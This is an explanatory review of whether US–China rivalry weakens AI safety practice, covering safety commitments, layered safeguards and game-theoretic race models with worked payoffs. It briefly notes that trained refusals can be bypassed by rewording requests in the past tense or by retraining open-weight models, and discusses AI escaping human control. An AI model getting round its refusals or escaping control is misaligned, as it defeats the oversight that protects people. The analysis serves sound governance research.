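# Does rivalry between states undermine AI safety? Safety commitments under geopolitical pressure and state access to frontier AI

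## The two claims and the terms they use

AI governance is the study of how companies, governments and international bodies steer the development of artificial intelligence. One of its subjects is how rivalry between states affects AI safety, which here means what people do to keep frontier models from causing harm. Frontier models are those among the most capable at a given time. The United States and China dominate AI development. Developers in the United States made 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, and developers in China made 24.2%, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

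Safety practice includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, watching how people use it, and holding back its release when tests go badly. Some companies have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test, limit, delay or stop AI development or use under stated conditions. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents setting out such commitments in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

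Over the same period, American politicians and executives have come to describe AI as a contest with China. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme's goal would be to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking on most or all tasks. In 2025 the White House put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) recount both episodes in *Against racing to AGI*, though they doubt that such a race is under way.

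The debate contains two separate claims:

- The erosion claim: competition between states, above all the United States and China, leads companies and governments to weaken AI safety practice.
- The use claim: a state with access to advanced AI will use it whatever safeguards its makers attach. A safeguard is a measure that limits what a model does or who may use it.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose fear of China leads an American company to halve its testing, while the American government buys the finished model on the company's terms and keeps to them. The erosion claim is then true and the use claim false. Suppose instead that a government with no serious rival buys a thoroughly tested model and uses it to read its own citizens' messages, which the terms forbid. The safeguards have then failed even though nobody cut testing, so the use claim is true and the erosion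 claim false.

The claims also need different evidence. The erosion claim is about a cause, so testing it means comparing what companies and governments did with what they would have done without the rivalry. The use claim is a prediction. Taken literally, it is false if a safeguard leads even one government to give up a use it wants. A weaker version, that safeguards seldom hold once a government thinks the stakes are high, is harder to refute and more plausible.

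### From a close rival to less safety work

The erosion claim depends on decision-makers cutting safety work because they believe that a rival is close, that arriving second would hurt them badly, and that safety work takes time. For the claim to hold, they must actually cut safety work, but the beliefs that lead them to do so can be false.

A state has reason to hurry only if a rival seems close enough that a few months could change who arrives first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to think wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the project's incautious pace, and adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an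 AI Race*, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

Arriving second must also look worse than the added danger of haste. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author, who invoke the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to warn that officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Analysts disagree about how bad arriving second would be. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. If a laggard, the competitor that is behind, can catch up within months, arriving first is worth less and justifies less risk.

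Safety work has to compete with progress for the same time, staff and computing power. Rendall and colleagues hold that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes this assumption for regulation, arguing that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind his argument concerns environmental law, where one review of the evidence found that rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That research is only loosely related to a laboratory's decision about whether to spend six more weeks testing a model.

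Even if decision-makers hold all these beliefs, they have options other than cutting safety work. A government can spend more, or it can slow the rival with export controls, which require a licence to supply a technology to foreign countries or persons. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, several analysts argued for tighter export controls rather than faster American development.

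Rivalry between states can undermine safety work only if someone who feels the rivalry also controls that work. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that this is so. In their model, governments guide their firms and can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. But the London research institute Chatham House observes that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI. A claim that a president's worry about China affects an American firm's test schedule therefore needs its own evidence.

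### The security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. The scholar John Herz coined the term in 1950. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and when attack has the advantage over defence. AI fits the first condition well, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix can also find flaws in a rival's software. Whether AI favours the attacker is less settled.

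A security dilemma can arise even if no state wants victory. In a race, arriving first must also be worth so much that each side gains by accepting more risk. The defence analyst Paul Scharre thinks the competition over AI looks more like an ordinary security dilemma than an arms race. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), he thinks so because AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology and because military spending on it has grown far more slowly than weapons spending does in real arms races. His argument is about armed forces, however, while the erosion claim mostly concerns models that private companies build with private money.

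The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

Abraham and colleagues adapt the story to AI. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to get there first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe. For example, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *c* is 1, and a country that keeps to the baseline pace has a one-in-four chance of beating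 an accelerating rival. The table below shows the expected payoffs, with country 1's first in each cell.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If country 2 holds back, country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

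If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3, accelerating against a cautious rival yields 5, less than the 6 from staying cautious. Against an accelerating rival, accelerating is still better (3 rather than 1). Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are now both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In general, the prisoner's dilemma holds only when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *x* is the cautious country's chance of arriving first.

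Game theorists call the version with the higher loss a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma and argue that the contest for superintelligence is one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, winning is worth *W*, a disaster does harm *D*, and whoever builds superintelligence causes a disaster with probability *q*. Building alone then beats a mutual pause only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. In the essay's example, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the tipping point is a 10% chance of disaster. Above that, a pause is stable provided each side can be sure of the other, so the hard part is verification, the means of checking that a party is keeping an agreement.

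These results depend on what leaders believe about the danger. If a government thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, its beliefs put it in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true odds are.

### Geopolitical and commercial pressure

An AI company can have strong reasons to hurry even without a foreign rival. Bengio and colleagues describe commercial and international pressure separately. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious firm. A country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers, particularly if it thinks other countries are not adopting them. Only the international pressure counts towards the erosion claim. If an American company shortens its tests because another American company is about to release a model, China did not cause the resulting loss of safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes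 the view that the actual race to AGI is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States.

Commercial competition does not always weaken safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they rarely compete by skimping on safety. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, attribute this to regulators who demand extensive testing before sale, heavy liability for harm, and buyers who prefer proven medicines. AI companies face much less pressure of this kind.

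Geopolitical pressure can also weaken safety testing indirectly. A legislature that fears China may decline to require testing, and companies that compete only with one another may then cut their tests. Rivalry between states would still be part of the cause, even if nobody at those companies had thought about China.

Timing can help separate the two pressures. If a company weakens a safety commitment just after a Chinese breakthrough, that is some evidence for the geopolitical explanation, whereas doing so just after a domestic competitor's launch supports the commercial one. But launches, funding rounds and political announcements often happen close together in this industry, so dates alone will rarely show which pressure was responsible.

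Stated reasons are easier to find but are weaker evidence, because a company that wants lighter rules in order to make money has a motive to cite China instead of profit. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could harm competitiveness and national security. Abiri documents this and an earlier use of the argument that had little to do with AI. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

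Reasons people give in private, or against their own interest, deserve more weight. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who reported that their background conversations with President Biden's senior team kept coming back to China, whatever officials said in public. That suggests the concern about China was more than a slogan, at least within that administration, though officials who brief reporters also want to make an impression.

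The most telling comparison is with organisations that face only one of the pressures. If firms with no foreign rival neglect safety just as much, commercial pressure is enough to explain the neglect. Grey and Segerie give the example of social media, where market competition failed to stop the spread of addictive products. The opposite case is a state laboratory with no customers, such as the Manhattan Project, whose haste cannot be explained by commercial pressure.

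### What stands between a state and a use of AI

The use claim concerns several layers of protection that different people control. Bengio and colleagues call the use of many layers "defence-in-depth", which developers adopt because no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable.

A company's own safety policy applies earliest, since it governs whether the company builds or releases a model. The company can rewrite this policy. Trained refusals are part of the model itself, because developers train it to decline harmful requests. They work without a human watching each conversation, but users can sometimes get round them with a simple rewording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense. A developer can also give a favoured customer a version trained to refuse less.

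Usage restrictions are contractual bans on certain uses of a model. They don't change what the model can do, so they work only if the company can detect a breach and is willing to confront the customer. Confronting the customer takes courage when it is the company's own government, as the dispute between the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. Law can bind a government more firmly than a contract can, if courts enforce it. But governments also write the law, and they often exempt their armed forces and intelligence services from it.

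Control over who gets the model covers account checks, licences, export controls and protecting the trained parameters from theft. These measures do little once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can then also train the model to stop refusing requests.

Which layers matter depends on the state. Control over access is the main barrier against a hostile foreign government. A company's home government may obtain the model lawfully, which leaves only the model's refusals, the contract and the law as barriers. A government that builds its own frontier model is bound only by its own rules. A fair test of the use claim therefore needs a case in which a particular layer stood in the way of something a government wanted to do. Governments' use of AI for purposes that the makers allow isn't evidence for or against the claim.

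### The main positions

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing endangers everyone because it invites war and the loss of human control over AI, as well as defeat by a rival. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely, arguing that a responsible leader needs a margin over its rivals, part of which it can later give up to get safety right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh regards the race as largely rhetoric, a story about China that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted. Abiri holds that safety and competitiveness go together, so a country that gives up regulation for speed ends up less secure.

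Aschenbrenner's position depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view must also account for some Chinese rhetoric, such as Xi Jinping's 2018 call for China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. But wanting to lead in a technology falls well short of racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is doing the latter. They worry that China may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

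## Mathematical models of states competing to develop a dangerous technology

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country has only two options. Real competitors choose how much care to take, and their choice depends on who is ahead, how much they would mind losing and what they know about each other. Several mathematical models include these factors and can show which conditions make a race more dangerous, given their assumptions, but not whether governments or companies meet those conditions. Nobody has fitted any of the models below to data on how states behave.

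### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

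Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much worse the team finds that outcome than its own safe success. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's safe success.

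Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard declines to overtake if

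*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. The paper gives the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40%. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could overtake at 0.5 and get a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for staying behind. With an enmity of 1 and the same lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70%.

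The laggard never builds anything in this example. All the danger comes from a leader that takes risks to stay ahead.

Because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, a policy that raises both can push risk either way. For instance, a government might widen its lead by denying a rival advanced chips, but also antagonise the rival. Suppose the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of disaster falls from 40% to 33%. If enmity rises to 0.8 instead, the probability rises to 50%. Such a policy reduces risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. There is no scale for measuring enmity between states, so the formula can't be used to determine whether a particular policy would reduce risk.

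### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues next draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Skimping on precautions can gain a team at most one point, so when *µ* is high, capability matters more than skimping. Raising *µ* always lowers the risk. The paper then compares teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table below applies its formulas to sample values.

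| Probability of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, a result the paper describes as surprising. Knowledge adds risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, while a leader that knows everyone's capability gambles if the runner-up is close. Which of these is worse depends on enmity and on *µ*.

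In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now know much more, partly because they can test the models their rivals release.

Adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to be the best of five. Otherwise, the model supports mergers and joint projects, which reduce the number of teams and may also reduce enmity.

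### When a laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous, because a laggard can win only by outscoring the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops this scoring rule. In its model, the laggard can win from behind, and both sides can wait.

In one model, two states learn about a technology over time, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or use some version of the technology against its rival. The most powerful version it can manage is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster, which harms both states and is always worse than losing. A weaker version, which the state understands better, is safer. At the highest level of knowledge, there is no risk of disaster.

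Whether the laggard gambles depends on how hostile the two states are and how well its older technology works. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the older technology has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. If they are very hostile and the older technology is fairly effective, the laggard uses that technology before learning how to make it safe. The danger then falls when the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. As an example, Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapons project, while Russia might.

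A reckless laggard can make the leader reckless too, because the leader may use a dangerous version of the technology early to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

The draft also finds that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3, and each use of a state's most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both states use their most powerful versions straight away. If it is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses a weaker version, and they use their most powerful versions only if they draw level. Above about 20%, neither state uses its most powerful version before mastering the technology. Cutting the chance of disaster per use from 18% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using their most powerful versions straight away.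 Larger improvements reduce the total risk, and small ones are less likely to increase it when enmity is high, because hostile states already use their most powerful versions.

Enmity has the most consistent effect of any factor in this model, since higher enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. A longer lead has no consistent effect, and Stafford and colleagues warn outside powers against trying to manage the gap between two rivals when they could work on reducing hostility. Their results describe the least dangerous stable outcome, so real states could do worse. The results also concern governments that deploy a technology themselves, as an army does with a weapon. A company deciding how long to test a model before release faces a rather different choice.

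### Pacing under a shared danger

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competitors would do this out of self-interest. The competitors they model are firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from zero up to a maximum rate. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than that maximum. While the more capable AI is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

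Let full speed be 1 and the speed of the safety threshold *g*. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which sums up how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing is not stable. The extra profit growth that both firms get from racing outweighs the danger to them.
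- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Two level firms at the threshold each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured against their initial profits. If its rival races, a firm slightly ahead gets 0.345 by racing too, but only 0.340 by slowing down. This is again a stag hunt, though the firm loses only 0.005 by slowing down alone.

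Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma and would have no reason to make even a perfectly enforceable promise to pace. The disaster might still be terrible for everyone else, but the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society.

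The formulas suggest how states might differ from firms. Two firms can both profit from better AI, but two states that care mainly about relative military power gain little when both advance. *β* is then close to *α*, so the lower cutoff falls towards zero while the upper one does not change. The states may both show restraint even when the danger is small, but they may also race pointlessly when it is considerable. What each state expects of the other therefore affects the outcome across a much wider range of danger levels.

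Faster safety research, greater danger and greater patience all make pacing more likely. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities can.

### Two kinds of information

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that cheats can race throughout the delay and build a lead before anyone responds. Pacing survives any delay when the hazard is high, but only a short enough one when the hazard is intermediate. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, so that rivals learn of progress before release.

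*Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model by the same two economists, treats stopping as permanent. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowledge increases danger, but the two models differ in what competitors learn and when. Armstrong's competitors learn who is ahead and then choose once, so none can respond to a rival's caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they choose repeatedly, so each can match the other's restraint if it can see what the other is doing.

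Learning the size of the lead can raise or lower safety. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both sides believe the lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.6. If they discover that the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. If they discover that it is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 1, which is complete safety. According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects states' investment in safety.

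### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure two separate reasons why racing laboratories may go too fast. The first is that every month of head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. The second is an externality, a harm that falls on others. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, so with three laboratories, each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

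The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower laboratory knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability. Every laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety and chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable.

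At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations. He then removes the causes of racing one at a time.

| Three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
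|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximise joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the danger they add, only 39% of the gap remains for removing the contest to close. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that bears a third of the danger acts as though every benefit of speed, including winning, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

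These percentages come from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of how much real companies want to win. He assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever spending his other assumptions don't explain. Its share also depends heavily on the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, laboratories would spend at least half their computing power on capability research even without a contest, because they prefer earlier rewards and bear only part of the risk.

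Other results are closer to those of the older models. With two laboratories instead of three, the takeoff lasts almost 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81%. Racing offsets part of the benefit of safety spending, as it can with safety improvements in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing laboratories would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%.

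No laboratory in Gan's model cuts its safety budget. The race is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn, so looking for cancelled tests or dismissed safety staff would not reveal this effect. The model also has no foreign rival. If its assumptions are roughly right, commercial competition alone is enough to produce a very dangerous race, so such a race would not be evidence that China had caused it.

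Rivalry with foreign states could still block one of the remedies. In the model, laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none of them can then get ahead. Gan points out that the findings would also reach foreign competitors, though he leaves this effect out of the model. A government worried about China would therefore have a reason to oppose publication.

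### From the models to real governments

The erosion claim says that fear of a foreign state leads to less safety work, and none of these models represents every step between the two. Stafford and colleagues model states that control the technology directly. Gan models firms that compete for profit, as do Fudenberg and Koh. The "teams" in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be states or firms. To connect the models of states with the models of firms, one would have to show how a government's fear changes a firm's prize, its rules or its beliefs about danger.

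The most important quantities are also hard to observe. Analysts can estimate a lead in capability by testing released AI models, but they can't test unreleased ones. They have no comparable way to measure enmity, the value of victory, or the probability of disaster. Researchers can at least use laboratory experiments to check whether people respond to these quantities as assumed in the equations.

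In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors pace themselves when the danger to them is great enough, so competition does not always make AI less safe. The models also show that a longer lead does not make AI safer when a capable laggard is desperate. Anyone who claims that competition between the United States and China makes AI less safe, or that a longer lead for one of them makes it safer, needs to say which conditions hold and how they know.

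### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a model to attack the argument for racing to superintelligence. They accept its two premises, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. But they argue that these premises make the race self-defeating, because a state would have to overcome three dangers to win.

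The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the premise that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, which they think is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

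Even if the state avoids war, it may lose control of the AI it builds. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene, so a state can gain a decisive advantage only if AI improves very rapidly. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the state that built it.

Even a controllable superintelligence would threaten the political system of the country that won the race to build it. The few people controlling it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. If the United States won, it could therefore lose the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

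Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

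That low bar comes from the model's payoffs. If a state that raced alone got 9 instead of 2, it would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it got 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no degree of trust would justify holding back. The argument therefore depends on how bad it would be to win alone.

The premises don't settle that, because they imply that loss of control is more likely than it would be if AI improved gradually, but not how likely it is. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate the probability, though their own example shows why it matters. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence at least as bad as losing control, it will build its own despite the danger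 to humanity.

The prediction of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that fear of a decisive disadvantage might still push a government to take that risk, as in the Cuban missile crisis. But if policymakers are that complacent, a state that understood the stakes early could race without provoking an attack. Katzke and Futerman answer that a state has no reason to race without a rival. That is true of a government that wants only security, but one that wants dominance or wealth would still have a reason to race.

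The trap therefore applies only to a state that wants superintelligence purely for defence and believes it would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage over China is a different policy. A government can relax safety rules to gain that ordinary advantage, and their argument gives no reason against doing so.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner starts from similar premises but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the United States should build a lead and later use part of it for safety work. He says the lead would also let the country negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

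The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives this idea some support. With enmity at 0.5, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, while one with an advantage of 0.5 can maintain complete safety. The leader in that model uses its whole lead for safety out of self-interest, because a disaster would hurt it too.

But that model assumes the lead already exists and leaves out the risks of gaining it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if safety research is not too far behind. If safety research is far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting, so it never stops racing. A country that gained its lead by developing the technology faster than safety research advanced might therefore never use that lead to pause. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a growing gap may also lead the laggard to take greater risks.

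A lead is also hard to keep. Katzke and Futerman argue that security tight enough to stop spies from erasing it could provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence first. The plan then requires China either to accept an American safety regime or to be defeated with losses that the United States can bear.

The safety-margin argument is therefore stronger for a country that is already comfortably ahead than for one that must take risks to gain that lead. Even the country that is ahead must want to use its lead for safety and recognise when to do so.

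### Whether speed could make states safer from one another

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND, includes Sarah Kreps's unusual case for a faster and more open path to AGI. She argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, which such a path would shorten. States misjudge one another when they can't tell what a rival can do, and she cites the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. Once it arrives, AGI might help governments avoid wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

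Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can track one another's progress through published test results, the scale of computing and similar signs. She concedes that a state which opens up while its rival stays secret may end up worse off, and that China might prefer secrecy. If competition makes states more secretive, as it often does, a faster race could worsen the confusion she wants to end. Openness without extra speed would avoid this problem, and Fudenberg and Koh recommend it.

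Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. On that schedule, moving faster could remove many years of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, moving faster would remove much less uncertainty, and each lost month of safety research would matter more.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will grow as AI improves. Kreps mainly worries that governments will misread one another and go to war by mistake, while Brundage also fears accidents and misuse. Speed might reduce the risk of misreading but increase the risk of accidents. Kreps does consider faulty AI, and suggests that armed forces test systems early and agree on how to respond to errors, but Gan's racing laboratories lack the time for such testing.

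## Experiments, simulation exercises and surveys

Race models assume that competitors respond to a rival's choices, to the gap between them and to the danger they face. To check whether people behave this way, researchers have paid volunteers to compete in a simple race and asked experts and officials to play governments and companies. They have also surveyed experts on how dangerous they think competition is. These methods all leave out much of what real governments face.

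### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. Software paired the participants, and each played a company competing with the other's for "technological supremacy". The instructions mentioned neither states nor AI.

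In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned points, worth two pence each, as the table below shows.

| Points earned in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe therefore earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

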